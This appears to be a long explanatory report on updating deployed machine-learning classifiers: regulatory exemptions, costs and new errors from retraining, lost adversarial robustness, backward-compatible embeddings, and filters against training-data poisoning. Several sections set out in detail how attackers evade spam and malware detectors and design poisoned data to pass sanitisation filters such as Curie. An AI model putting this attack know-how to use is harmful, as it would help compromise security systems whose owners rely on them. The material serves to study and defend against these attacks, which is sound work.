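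Legal duties also depend on who installs the fix. If a hospital adds its own smoothing filter and the change is substantial, the hospital legally becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. A hospital that wants this kind of protection would do better to ask the company for it, or to choose something like the signature check, which doesn't change the software's answers.

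Reviewing one system at a time can also miss problems that a changed model causes in other systems that use its output. In an example from CERRE, a vendor recalibrates its surgical risk score within an approved change plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But another vendor's monitoring software uses that score to set its alarm thresholds, so its alarms may get worse without any review.

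### Does the exemption reward leaving old models alone?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. He argued that it would give companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems before the rules began, because those systems carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, said that a hiring system put on sale before December 2027, for example, may stay outside the act indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. Both spoke in April 2026, before the text was final, but the final text kept the exemption and moved the cut-off later.

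Their main worry was a rush to launch, but the same rule gives companies a reason to leave an exempt system alone afterwards. Suppose the X-ray company considers retraining in 2029. If it goes ahead, it has to pay for the retraining and for a review under device law, meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment. If it keeps the weak model, it avoids all of this. Article 15 makes the problem worse because its requirement that systems resist adversarial examples would apply to the company only if it tried to fix the model.

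For the same reason, Article 15 is a weak argument against the critics. It applies to new systems, substantially modified systems and, from August 2030, systems for public authorities, but not to exempt private systems that are left unchanged.

Other product law is a better reply, at least for medical devices. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves existing product safety rules in force. EU device law requires makers to monitor their products in use and correct dangerous faults, so the X-ray company couldn't ignore a known way of hiding collapsed lungs. A hiring classifier has no comparable safety regulator. Data protection and discrimination law apply to it, but neither is designed to make it resist applicants who hide keywords in their CVs.

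Liability gives makers another reason to fix weak models. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a maker can be liable if someone is hurt because it failed to supply a security update that its software needed to stay safe. The directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under rules from 1985. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, so a patient whose collapsed lung was missed might have a claim, but someone who lost a job to a cheating applicant would not.

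The recital on existing systems lists legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use as reasons for the exemption. If every old system had to comply on the same day, some owners would withdraw useful ones because they couldn't afford the assessment or find anyone to do it in time.

The critics are right about the incentive, but it will be strongest for privately owned Annex III systems, where little other law requires security. Nobody can measure its effect yet because the cut-off dates haven't passed. Until then, the exemption encourages owners to make changes early, since only changes made after the cut-off end it. The X-ray company can retrain before August 2028, go through the usual device review and keep its exempt status. An owner who knows that an Annex III classifier is weak has until December 2027 to retrain it and stay exempt.

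### Banks

The guidance SR 11-7 shaped how US banks checked their models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. Three banking regulators jointly issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI but covers other machine learning, including typical fraud classifiers.

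Before first using a model, banks generally have people with enough independence and expertise validate it by checking its design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. In urgent cases, a bank may use the model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. This could help a bank that has to replace a fraud model during an attack. Under the guidance, banks should still validate and monitor vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

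SR 26-2 is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Banks therefore have more freedom than device makers have under approval rules. A bank that says it is delaying the replacement of a fraud model because the regulator requires validation may be following its own policy, which it can change.

Some wrappers also fall outside the guidance, because its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A bank can therefore add a rule that blocks a card after ten failed payments in an hour with less formal checking than it would need for a learned detector of unusual payments, which would count as a model. The definition may change again, since the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces an upcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

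### Vehicles and other digital products

UN Regulation No. 156 governs how carmakers in the EU, Japan and many other countries update vehicle software. It requires them to have a certified process for managing updates and to check, before each one, whether it affects anything the authorities examined when they approved that type of vehicle. A carmaker would probably have to take a retrained pedestrian detector for emergency braking back to the approval authority, but could release a better voice assistant after recording its own assessment.

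The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, including software, but not medical devices or cars, which have their own rules. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products that were already on sale. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, makers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, usually through security updates, for a support period that is normally at least five years.

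As with the AI Act, products on the market before that date come under the main duties only after a substantial modification. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on software updates is whether an update brings new or greater risks, such as a new route of attack. A filter that only blocks malicious files should usually not count as a substantial modification, but a replacement model with weaknesses of its own might.

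The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include a malware detector's weakness to evasion. But almost every classifier has some adversarial examples, and no update removes them all. It is not yet clear how authorities will apply a duty to fix vulnerabilities to a weakness that makers can only reduce.

The British government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, from January 2025, includes provisions for models that cannot be updated. Under the code, developers should supply security updates where possible and have contingency plans to reduce the risk where they can't. They should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. The European standards body ETSI adopted much the same requirements in a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Neither document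 prescribes a defence for a model that cannot be updated, so the owner has to choose one and show that it works.

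## What does replacing a classifier cost, and can it weaken security?

Even when nobody has to approve the change, replacing a classifier takes labelled data, computing time, testing and adjustments to every system that uses its output. The new model will also make some mistakes that the old one didn't. Even if it is more robust on average, it may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted.

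### What the owner pays for

Someone has to label the new model's training data. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) notes that careful labelling costs so much that teams use crowd workers or social media tags instead. In its experiments, adding a lot of noisy data often raised overall accuracy but also introduced new errors. For malware detection, *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day, which makes it expensive even to store them all, let alone retrain on them.

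Training takes more computation if the new model has to resist attacks. Ordinary training needs one pass forward and back through the model for each batch of examples. Adversarial training that runs PGD for ten steps on each batch needs about eleven such passes. Older estimates may be too high, though. A method from 2020 replaces PGD with a random starting point and a single step, and gives similar results on images. For malware detectors that read raw files, *EXE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 paper whose title describes robust training "in hours, not months". An owner who ruled out adversarial training because of an older cost estimate should get a new one.

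The owner then has to test the new model against the old one. Abnormal AI's *Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models* describes how the email security company does this, often on its most recent logs, which it keeps out of training. The company also calibrates the new model's scores to match the probability of an attack. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019), from the security company FireEye, explains that security products use lists of files to allow or block regardless of the model's output, partly to cover the model's known mistakes. A new model makes different mistakes, so the company has to test it on large collections of files and update the lists.

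Other systems may also rely on what the old model did well. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a finance department uses text recognition software to read receipts and checks them against a blocklist of fake company names such as "G00gle llc." The software's makers then release a version that is more accurate overall but sometimes reads a zero as the letter O. It reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the receipt goes through, even though the finance department has changed nothing and believes its system has improved.

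Thresholds set for the old model's scores need retuning, even if the new model uses the same scale. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes this problem at Sift, which gives online transactions a fraud score from 0 to 100. A customer might block everything above 95. If the new model scores more transactions above 95, the customer blocks more sales, including some honest ones. If it scores fewer above 95, more fraud may get through.

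How much a shift in scores affects analysts depends on how much traffic they already reviewed. If the share of traffic sent to review grows from 20% to 21%, they have 5% more work, but if it grows from 0.5% to 1.5%, their work triples. Before launching a new model, Sift runs the old and new models on different samples of each customer's traffic and compares the share that scores above each threshold. If the difference is large, Sift either rescales the new scores or advises the customer to move the threshold. Neither Dadok nor Krisiloff estimates what this work costs.

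Finally, the owner pays for any accuracy lost to adversarial training every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

### New mistakes in a better model

A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate on m test inputs is

NFR = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f_old(xⱼ) = yⱼ and f_new(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ],

where yⱼ is the correct category of input xⱼ, and 1[…] counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a company tests an old and a new spam filter on the same 100 messages:

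| | New filter right | New filter wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter right | 85 | 5 |
| Old filter wrong | 8 | 2 |

The new filter raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, but its negative flip rate, the share of inputs that the old filter got right and the new one gets wrong, is 5%. Per 100 inputs, it corrects eight old mistakes and makes five new ones. A filter that corrected three mistakes and made no new ones would have the same accuracy, but users would probably prefer it, since they may have learned to work around the old filter's mistakes and won't expect new ones.

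Papers on this subject calculate the rate of new mistakes, meaning messages that the old filter got right and the new one gets wrong, in two ways. The formula divides the 5 new mistakes by all 100 messages, which gives 5%. Srivastava and colleagues divide them by the 90 messages that the old filter got right, which gives 5.6%. They also recommend checking how many of the new filter's mistakes are ones the old filter didn't make, which here is 5 out of 7.

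Some flips happen even when the data and the algorithm stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Each model was right about 70.5% of the time, but the second model in a pair misclassified about 5.5% of the cases that the first had classified correctly. The owner of a fixed learner can therefore expect some negative flips from routine retraining too.

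Krisiloff measured the new mistakes that retraining introduces in malware detection, using EMBER, a public collection of data on 1.1 million Windows programs. He trained a detector on files from January to August 2017, tested it on files from September and October, added its mistakes to the training data and retrained it. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new detector made 246 mistakes that the old one had not, or 0.12% of the files. It corrected roughly three old mistakes for each new one. Retraining therefore helped on average, but it can expose a customer to malware that the old detector would have caught.

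Two other ways of retraining did better on both counts. The detector was a set of 1,000 decision trees whose outputs are added together. Keeping all 1,000 and training 100 more cut the new mistakes to 113, with an accuracy of 99.34%. This works only if the features stay the same. Krisiloff also tried giving less weight to the files that the old detector had misclassified, so that training penalized a repeated mistake less than a new one. This reached 99.38% accuracy with 0.09% negative flips, perhaps because some of those files were mislabeled. Mandiant's *Churn-aware machine learning for cybersecurity threat detection*, a patent document, describes the same idea. It may suit an owner who can't change the learning algorithm, because many algorithms accept weights on the training examples.

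If both models are neural networks of the same design, the owner can also blend them. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, started from the old model, trained it further on old and new data together, and then averaged the two sets of weights:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new.

The blend is the new model at α = 0 and the old model at α = 1. On tasks such as sorting questions to a banking assistant, an intermediate α usually kept the new model's accuracy while cutting its negative flips to as little as a third. Blending can't help an owner move from an SVM to a neural network, because the two have no matching weights to average.

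### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2021, called positive-congruent training (PCT). It trains the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In the form that Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, use, the new model f minimises

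Σᵢ { L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (α + β · 1[old model right on xᵢ]) · ½‖f(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)‖² }.

The first term, L, is the ordinary training loss. The last factor measures how far the new model's scores are from the old model's. α sets how strongly PCT penalizes this difference on every example, β adds to the penalty where the old model was right, and λ sets the weight of the whole penalty.

Suppose the old spam filter gives a message a score of 4 and the new one gives it 1. Half the squared difference is 4.5. With λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 2, the penalty is 13.5 if the old filter was right and 4.5 if it was wrong, so the new filter is freer to depart from the old one's mistakes than from its correct answers. The method needs the old model's scores, which a company leaving a vendor may not have if the vendor returned only verdicts.

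PCT reduces negative flips but leaves many of them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that gain new categories in an update. The new categories crowd the old ones, so an image that was well inside its category may end up near a boundary. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the negative flip rate was 14.0% with a plain update, 11.9% with the best version of PCT, and 9.3% with the paper's own method. That method gives the new categories a bonus during training, which forces the model to separate the old categories more clearly, and removes the bonus afterward. A detector that sorts malware into families faces this problem whenever a new family appears, but a spam filter with two fixed categories doesn't.

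### Losing protection against attacks

An update can also remove protection without causing an ordinary negative flip. The two-word filter from earlier scores messages as 2x₁ − x₂ − 3, where x₁ counts sales words and x₂ counts office words. A message with six sales words and no office words scores 9. A spammer who can change up to three words does best by misspelling three sales words, which lowers the score to 3, so the filter still blocks the message.

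The company replaces this filter with one that scores messages as x₁ − 3x₂ − 1. The original message scores 5, so the new filter blocks it too. But each added office word now lowers the score by 3, so adding three of them brings it down to −4, and the message reaches the inbox.

Angioni and colleagues call this a robustness negative flip. The rate is

RNF = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f_old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and f_new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ],

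where x′ⱼ is the most damaging permitted version of input j against the old model and x″ⱼ is the most damaging one against the new model. The attacker gets a fresh attempt against each. If an old filter withstands attack on 35 of 100 messages and a new one on 50, robust accuracy has risen by 15 points. But if the 50 include only 29 of the original 35, the robustness flip rate is 6%.

To see how often this happens, Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 image classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard and simulated replacing each with each of the others. They attacked 2,000 test images with 50 steps of AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images withstood the attack under the old model but not under the new one.

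In one of these updates, robust error (the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds) fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The update protected 144 more images but removed protection from 126 others, a net gain of 18. An owner who looked only at the error rates would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

Some of the losses may not be real, because a stronger attack might have fooled the old model on those images too, and they would then not count as flips.

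Robustness flips also matter less to an owner whose old model has no defences than to one upgrading a hardened model. An input must have protection before it can lose it, so the robustness flip rate can't exceed the old model's robust accuracy. Attackers evaded the linear PDF detector almost every time, so its robustness flip rate could only be very low. For the owner of an undefended model, ordinary negative flips are the bigger concern.

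### Keeping old protection during an update

PCT can make the loss of protection much worse, because it works only with unaltered inputs. Angioni and colleagues tested it and two alternatives on the ten updates in which the new model improved both accuracy and robustness and the robustness flip rate was above 3%. The results for one update, in per cent, were:

| Model | Test error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness flips |
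| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 15.48 | – | 44.05 | – |
| New model, unchanged | 12.89 | 3.27 | 40.65 | 5.25 |
| New model after PCT | 5.35 | 1.12 | 84.05 | 40.35 |
| New model after PCAT | 8.81 | 1.65 | 47.00 | 8.35 |
| New model after RCAT | 11.81 | 2.27 | 40.45 | 4.85 |

PCT more than halved the ordinary error and cut negative flips to about 1%. But it also removed most of the new model's robustness, and the attack now succeeded on 84% of images. A company that checked only accuracy and negative flips would choose this version and end up with far weaker protection than before the update.

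PCAT combines PCT with adversarial training by applying the same formula to attacked inputs. It did less damage than PCT but still left the new model weaker than the old one. This may be partly because PCAT pulls the new model towards the old one even where the new one is better.

Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) changes this. It minimises

Σᵢ max over permitted x′ᵢ of { γ·L(yᵢ, f(x′ᵢ)) + α·D(f, f_src) + β·1[old model right on x′ᵢ]·D(f, f_old) },

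where D is half the squared distance between two models' scores on x′ᵢ. As in ordinary adversarial training, the maximum picks the worst permitted version of each input. The γ term rewards correct answers on these attacked inputs. The α term keeps the model close to f_src, the new robust model that the owner wants to install, and the β term keeps it close to the old model, but only on attacked inputs that the old model still classified correctly. The three weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to the old model's behaviour leaves less for the others.

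RCAT avoided the collapse but barely reduced robustness flips. Across the ten updates, the average rate fell by 0.18 points, from about 4.9% to 4.7%, or fewer than four images in 2,000. The rate rose in three of the ten updates. RCAT helped more clearly on unaltered images, where it reduced negative flips by one point and test error by 1.6 points on average. Robust error rose by only 0.3 points.

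Angioni and colleagues also proved that a model trained with such a constraint still approaches the best model that satisfies it, at the usual rate of 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows. An owner can't tell much from this about how many flips will remain with the data they actually have. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that RCAT only mitigates the problem, and they tested it only on small images. An owner who upgrades a hardened model should attack both versions on the same inputs and check which inputs lost protection.

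### Malware detectors that forget

For a malware detector, a negative flip can mean that an updated version misses a virus the previous version caught. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how often this happens. They divided several years of Android apps into three-month periods, updated a detector after each period, and compared it with its previous version on past and current apps. Most of the updates used continual learning, a family of methods that train on new data without retraining on all the old data.

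With one such method, which discourages changes to weights that mattered earlier, a small neural network newly missed an average of 3.4% of all malware tested per update on one dataset. A linear SVM using different features newly missed 6.4%. Ghiani and colleagues describe these results as 3–6% of previously detected malware, but their formula divides by all malware tested, including samples the old detector had already missed, so the share of previously detected malware is slightly higher.

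Retraining on all the old data cut the SVM's losses to about 2%, and adding PCT to continual learning did about as well, at 1.9%. PCT also raised the SVM's combined score for detection and false alarms. On another dataset, however, PCT lowered the share of all malware that the neural network detected from 85% to 81%, even though it cut newly missed malware from 2.9% to 1.8%.

These tests used malware as it appeared in the wild, without computing new attacks against each detector. They therefore don't show whether PCT damages a malware detector's resistance to evasion as badly as it did with images. *EXE-Bench* cites a paper on balancing robustness and regression in Windows malware detectors, so researchers have started on that question.

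An attacker could exploit forgetting. Rahman and colleagues describe a "retrograde malware attack" on a detector whose vendor saves money by updating it only on new samples. After several updates the detector no longer recognises some old malware, and the attacker sends it out again, perhaps with small changes. The attacker doesn't have to compute anything or know how the model works.

The same could happen to the spam filter. If the operator retrains it only on the latest mail, in which every spammer writes "che4p", the filter may lose its weight on "cheap". A spammer can then go back to the normal spelling.

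Rahman and colleagues present this as a threat model and report no cases of it. Many antivirus products also keep signatures, which are exact descriptions of known malicious files and would stop an unchanged old virus. But Ghiani and colleagues point out that signatures fail against slightly modified files.

A classifier updated with only new data can forget what it learned from older data. Rahman and colleagues measured this on Windows programs from 2018. A detector they updated each month with only new data averaged 93.1% accuracy on everything seen so far, compared with 96.4% for one retrained on all the data. Malware changes quickly enough to make forgetting a constant problem. The January data contained 913 malware families, of which 551 appeared again in February, along with 425 new ones.

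Their remedy, MADAR, keeps a limited set of old samples and mixes them into each update. Half of the malware it keeps is typical of its family and half is unusual, so that the detector can still recognize the variety within each family. On Android apps, MADAR reached 96.9% accuracy with a limit of 50,000 samples, against 97.3% for full retraining with 680,000.

Choosing the old samples at random is simpler than using MADAR and, with the same budget of 50,000, also gave 96.9%. On the Windows data, it came within 0.1 points of MADAR. MADAR's advantage was larger for small budgets and for sorting malware into families. An operator who only needs to separate malware from harmless software can prevent much of the forgetting by keeping a large random sample of old data, if the company still has that data.

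### Stored faces and other embeddings

Replacing a face matcher has a further cost. A face matcher turns each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photos of the same person. A company that uses face recognition to admit staff stores an embedding for each employee and compares it with a new one computed at the door. Image and document search engines work similarly, with a stored gallery that may contain billions of items.

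A new model encodes photos differently, so its embeddings can't be compared with the stored ones. The company has to run every stored photo through the new model, which engineers call backfilling. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) describes this as slow and computationally intensive for large galleries. If the company kept only the embeddings and deleted the photos after enrolment, it has to photograph everyone again.

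A backward-compatible model avoids this because its embeddings work with the old gallery. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, give the standard definition, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a fresh photo a and a stored photo b,

d(new(a), old(b)) ≤ d(old(a), old(b)) if they show the same person, and

d(new(a), old(b)) ≥ d(old(a), old(b)) if they show different people,

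where d is the distance between two embeddings. Suppose the old model placed an employee's fresh photo at a distance of 0.4 from the stored one, and a stranger's at 0.9. The new model has to place the employee at 0.4 or closer and the stranger at 0.9 or further. If this held for every pair, the company could keep both its gallery and its threshold. Checking every pair is impractical for a large gallery, so researchers usually test whether the search results improve overall.

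Shen and colleagues achieved compatibility by training the new model against the old model's final layer, which they kept fixed. New embeddings must therefore be close to the old reference point for their category. This often makes the new model less accurate than one trained without this constraint, so the owner loses part of the improvement that justified the upgrade. The 2025 paper shifts the reference points slightly to try to recover some of the lost accuracy.

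The 2026 method needs no special training. It uses the scores that a classifier gives to each of its training categories as the embedding. Two models trained separately on the same categories both learn to give a photo of a cat a high score for "cat", so their score lists are comparable. A fixed formula corrects for categories added later. But the models must share categories, so two vendors who trained their face matchers on different people couldn't use this method to make their products compatible.

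Owners can also leave both models unchanged and train an adapter, a small model that translates new embeddings into the old format. They can then backfill the gallery gradually. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) suggests starting with the items furthest from the average of their category, which are likely to benefit most.

Gradual migration can make the system less accurate than before the upgrade. *PoTAS* (Byun, Chang and Moon, 2026) studied partly migrated galleries on tasks such as finding the image that matches a caption. In some upgrades, the new model gave higher similarity scores than the old one for every query, so a search that ranked all the scores together always put an item from the migrated part first. With 10% of the gallery migrated, the right answer was usually in the other 90%, so accuracy fell sharply below the old model's.

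One remedy rescales the new scores so that the highest scores from each part have a similar average and spread, allowing for the size of each part. On average, this beat the old model from the start of the migration, without retraining either main model.

A face matcher with a single threshold could have the same problem, though Byun and colleagues didn't test face matching. If the new model's scores run higher, a stranger may pass a threshold set for the old model. The company would need to set separate thresholds for old and new records, or rescale the scores, before migrating the first employee. It would also need to test the combined system against attack, because a model that finds the right match more often in ordinary use isn't necessarily harder to fool.

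## Can filtering the training data protect a learner that cannot be changed?

The owner of a fixed learner can try to remove poisoned examples before each retraining. Several filters do this well when attackers don't account for them, but an attacker who plans for the filter can often get enough poisoned examples past it to do serious damage. Training many copies of the classifier on separate data or controlling who supplies the data gives better protection, though both require more resources than filtering.

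None of this helps a frozen model. Filtering also isn't meant to stop evasion, although some owners rewrite their training data for that purpose.

### A filter between the buffer and the learner

Laishram and Phoha designed Curie, a filter for systems that retrain periodically from a buffer of new data. It sits between the buffer and the learner, an SVM, which trains on whatever passes through. They considered learning algorithms that resist poisoning by design, but set them aside as difficult to integrate with existing systems. They also decided against letting several classifiers vote, because an earlier method of that kind needed between 3 and 50 classifiers.

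The filter targets the SVM attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in which a poisoned example looks like an ordinary member of one category but carries the label of the other. In the two-word spam filter, this could be a message with four sales words and one office word, labelled as legitimate. Plenty of spam has those word counts, so a search for unusual messages would miss it. Only the combination of words and label is odd, and Curie looks for it in five steps:

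1. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the features into a smaller set of numbers that keeps most of the variation.
2. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups examples that lie close together, ignoring their labels. It can find clusters of any shape, and nobody has to tell it how many there are.
3. Curie adds the label to each example as one more coordinate, with the value 0 for one category and ω for the other.
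4. It gives each example a score, which is the average squared distance to the other examples in its cluster, including the label coordinate.
5. It converts the scores to z-scores (the number of standard deviations above the mean) and discards every example above a threshold θ, for instance 1.645.

In the fourth step, the paper's pseudocode compares each example with ten random members of the cluster instead of all of them, as the text describes. Sampling is faster but makes the scores noisier.

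An idealised example, which isn't in the paper, shows why the method works. Suppose the data form one cluster in which the average squared distance between features is 4, and ω is 10. A difference in label adds ω² = 100 to the squared distance between two examples. If 2% of the cluster is poison, a clean example differs in label from that 2%, so it scores 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6. A poisoned example differs in label from the other 98%, so it scores 4 + 0.98 × 100 = 102. The mean score is 7.92 and the standard deviation is 13.44, so a poisoned example has a z-score of (102 − 7.92)/13.44 = 7, far above the threshold.

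### How well Curie worked on handwritten digits

Laishram and Phoha tested the Curie filter on 2,500 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They added up to 125 poisoned images and trained a linear SVM with and without the filter. The false positive rate here is the share of images of one digit that the SVM mistakes for the other. In an authentication system, it would be the share of intruders who get in.

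| Poison added | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, Curie | False positives, no filter | False positives, Curie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 3% | 0.934 | 0.991 | 0.128 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.851 | 0.990 | 0.221 | 0.019 |

The filter removed almost all of the damage and did little harm when there was no attack. It did less well with three digits, where about 2.8% poison lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.918 and Curie raised it to 0.961.

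Accuracy depends on ω. With 2% poison, it was 0.957 without a filter and 0.992 with ω anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000. It was 0.948 at ω = 1 and 0.917 at ω = 10,000, both worse than with no filter. Laishram and Phoha conclude that Curie is not very sensitive to ω, which is true across a wide middle range. They don't explain the drop at 10,000. The single-cluster example doesn't predict it either, so the cause is presumably something the example leaves out, such as clusters that naturally contain both digits. An owner would need to try several values on its own data, with some artificial poison mixed in.

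The paper also gives a formula for the smallest suitable ω, but it prints two versions. The main text has

ω² ≥ (θ² − 1)/(1 − ρ) · icd_max,

where ρ is the expected share of poison and icd_max is the largest average squared distance within any cluster. The appendix ends with θ − 1 in place of θ² − 1, and its derivation supports that version. With θ = 1.645, the main text asks for an ω about 1.6 times as large, a small difference given how wide the workable range was. A bigger problem is that the derivation treats θ as a ratio between two distances, while the filter uses it as a z-score. Neither version therefore guarantees that the filter will catch the poison.

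### How an attacker could get past Curie

In the single-cluster example, the z-score of the poison depends only on its share r of the cluster:

z = √((1 − r)/r).

Both ω and the feature distance cancel out of z. Adding poison raises the mean and standard deviation that Curie measures the poison against. Above a poison share of about 27%, z falls below 1.645 and all the poison passes the filter.

Few attackers could supply 27% of a buffer, but an attacker may only need to dominate a small cluster. For example, a buffer might hold 1,000 messages, with the same ω and feature distances as before. Of these, 968 are clean messages in the main clusters, and each has the same label as its neighbours. The attacker places 30 poisoned messages around two clean ones in an otherwise empty region. Each poisoned message has the same label as nearly all of its neighbours, so its z-score is only about 1.4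 and Curie keeps it. The two clean messages have z-scores above 21, and Curie discards them as poison.

This calculation uses invented data, and the paper reports no attempt at such an attack. Laishram and Phoha note that an attacker would need poisoned data that passes the filter and still misleads the SVM. They knew of no attack that did both and left open whether one was possible.

### Testing each example before accepting it

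Reject on negative impact (RONI), which Barreno and colleagues tested on the spam filter SpamBayes, measures how each new message affects the classifier's accuracy. It trains a small classifier on 100 messages, trains it again with the candidate message added, and compares the two on 100 labeled quiz messages. It repeats this with three different sets and averages the change. RONI rejects the candidate if accuracy drops much more than it does for ordinary messages, with the threshold set at three standard deviations below the median change. SpamBayes itself stays the same and only has to train more often.

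Researchers tested this defense against two versions of an attack in which spam padded with ordinary words trains the spam filter to block legitimate mail. A dictionary attack uses a huge list of common words. A focused attack uses words that the attacker expects in one particular future email, such as an order to a competitor.

The strongest dictionary attack poisoned 1% of a 1,000-message inbox and cut SpamBayes's recognition rate for legitimate mail from 97% to under 5%. The RONI filter rejected every dictionary-attack message and restored the rate to 95%.

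RONI was much less effective against focused attacks. When the attacker guessed all the words in the target email, SpamBayes sent the target to the spam folder 86% of the time without RONI and 66% of the time with it. RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. A dictionary attack harms mail of every kind, so the damage appears in the quiz, but a focused attack harms one email that the quiz messages may not resemble. The owner could make RONI more likely to catch focused attacks by adding quiz messages that resemble the mail the owner most needs to receive.

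RONI made training about a hundred times slower in these unoptimised experiments. It also wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, though this did no overall harm. Recognition of legitimate mail fell by two points, while recognition of spam rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had made the filter less accurate. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI might reject examples of a new kind of spam because they look different from the old kind. A spam filter's operator can't easily accept that, since learning about new spam is the main reason to retrain.

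### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Curie and RONI faced attackers who made no attempt to get past them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker does try. "Data sanitization" is their term for removing anomalous examples before training. They considered five filters, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of each category:

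- The L2 filter removes examples that are far from the centre of their category.
- The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two centres.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that fit it worst.
- The SVD filter removes examples that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour.

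The learner was a linear SVM. The attacker could add poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data, and had to produce a single set that did damage whichever filter was in use. Older attacks failed because the filters caught them.

One of the two ideas behind the new attacks is to put the poison in a few tight groups, so that each poisoned example has close neighbours and looks normal to any filter that compares it with nearby data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-category SVM and a filter with fixed limits, copies of just two poisoned examples, one in each category, can achieve any result that many different ones can. Deleting duplicates wouldn't stop this, since the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

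The other idea is aimed at the L2 and slab filters. Adding 3% poison barely moves their category centres, so the attacker can work out in advance how far from the centre an example may lie and search for the most harmful example within that limit. In the fastest version, the attacker first picks a bad model that the learner could plausibly arrive at, then calculates which poison would produce that model.

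The best attack raised the SVM's error on the Enron email dataset from 3% to 24%, even against the most effective filter. It added about 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 clean training emails. On IMDB film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to raise the Enron error to 17%.

The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. Koh and colleagues partly tested the effect of this knowledge by changing the learner's loss function or shortening its training without telling the attacker. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. A human reader might also notice the poison, because it needs only plausible word counts and doesn't have to form sentences. An operator who reads a sample of each buffer therefore has some protection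 that these experiments did not test.

The attacks barely affected an SVM that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, and earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab filters are enough to protect that dataset. The two digits are easy to separate, and each image has only 784 features, whereas the Enron emails have more than 5,000. Curie's good results also come from digits, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on email.

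Tests with random errors are even less informative. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) randomly changed the labels of programs from seven malware families. The accuracy of an SVM hardly moved until they had changed more than 60% of the labels. With seven families to choose from, the true label probably remained the most common one for each kind of program. Carefully chosen poison, at only 3%, made the Enron spam filter wrong about a quarter of the time, so an owner who tested only random errors might wrongly conclude that an SVM needs no data filter.

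### Have newer filters done better?

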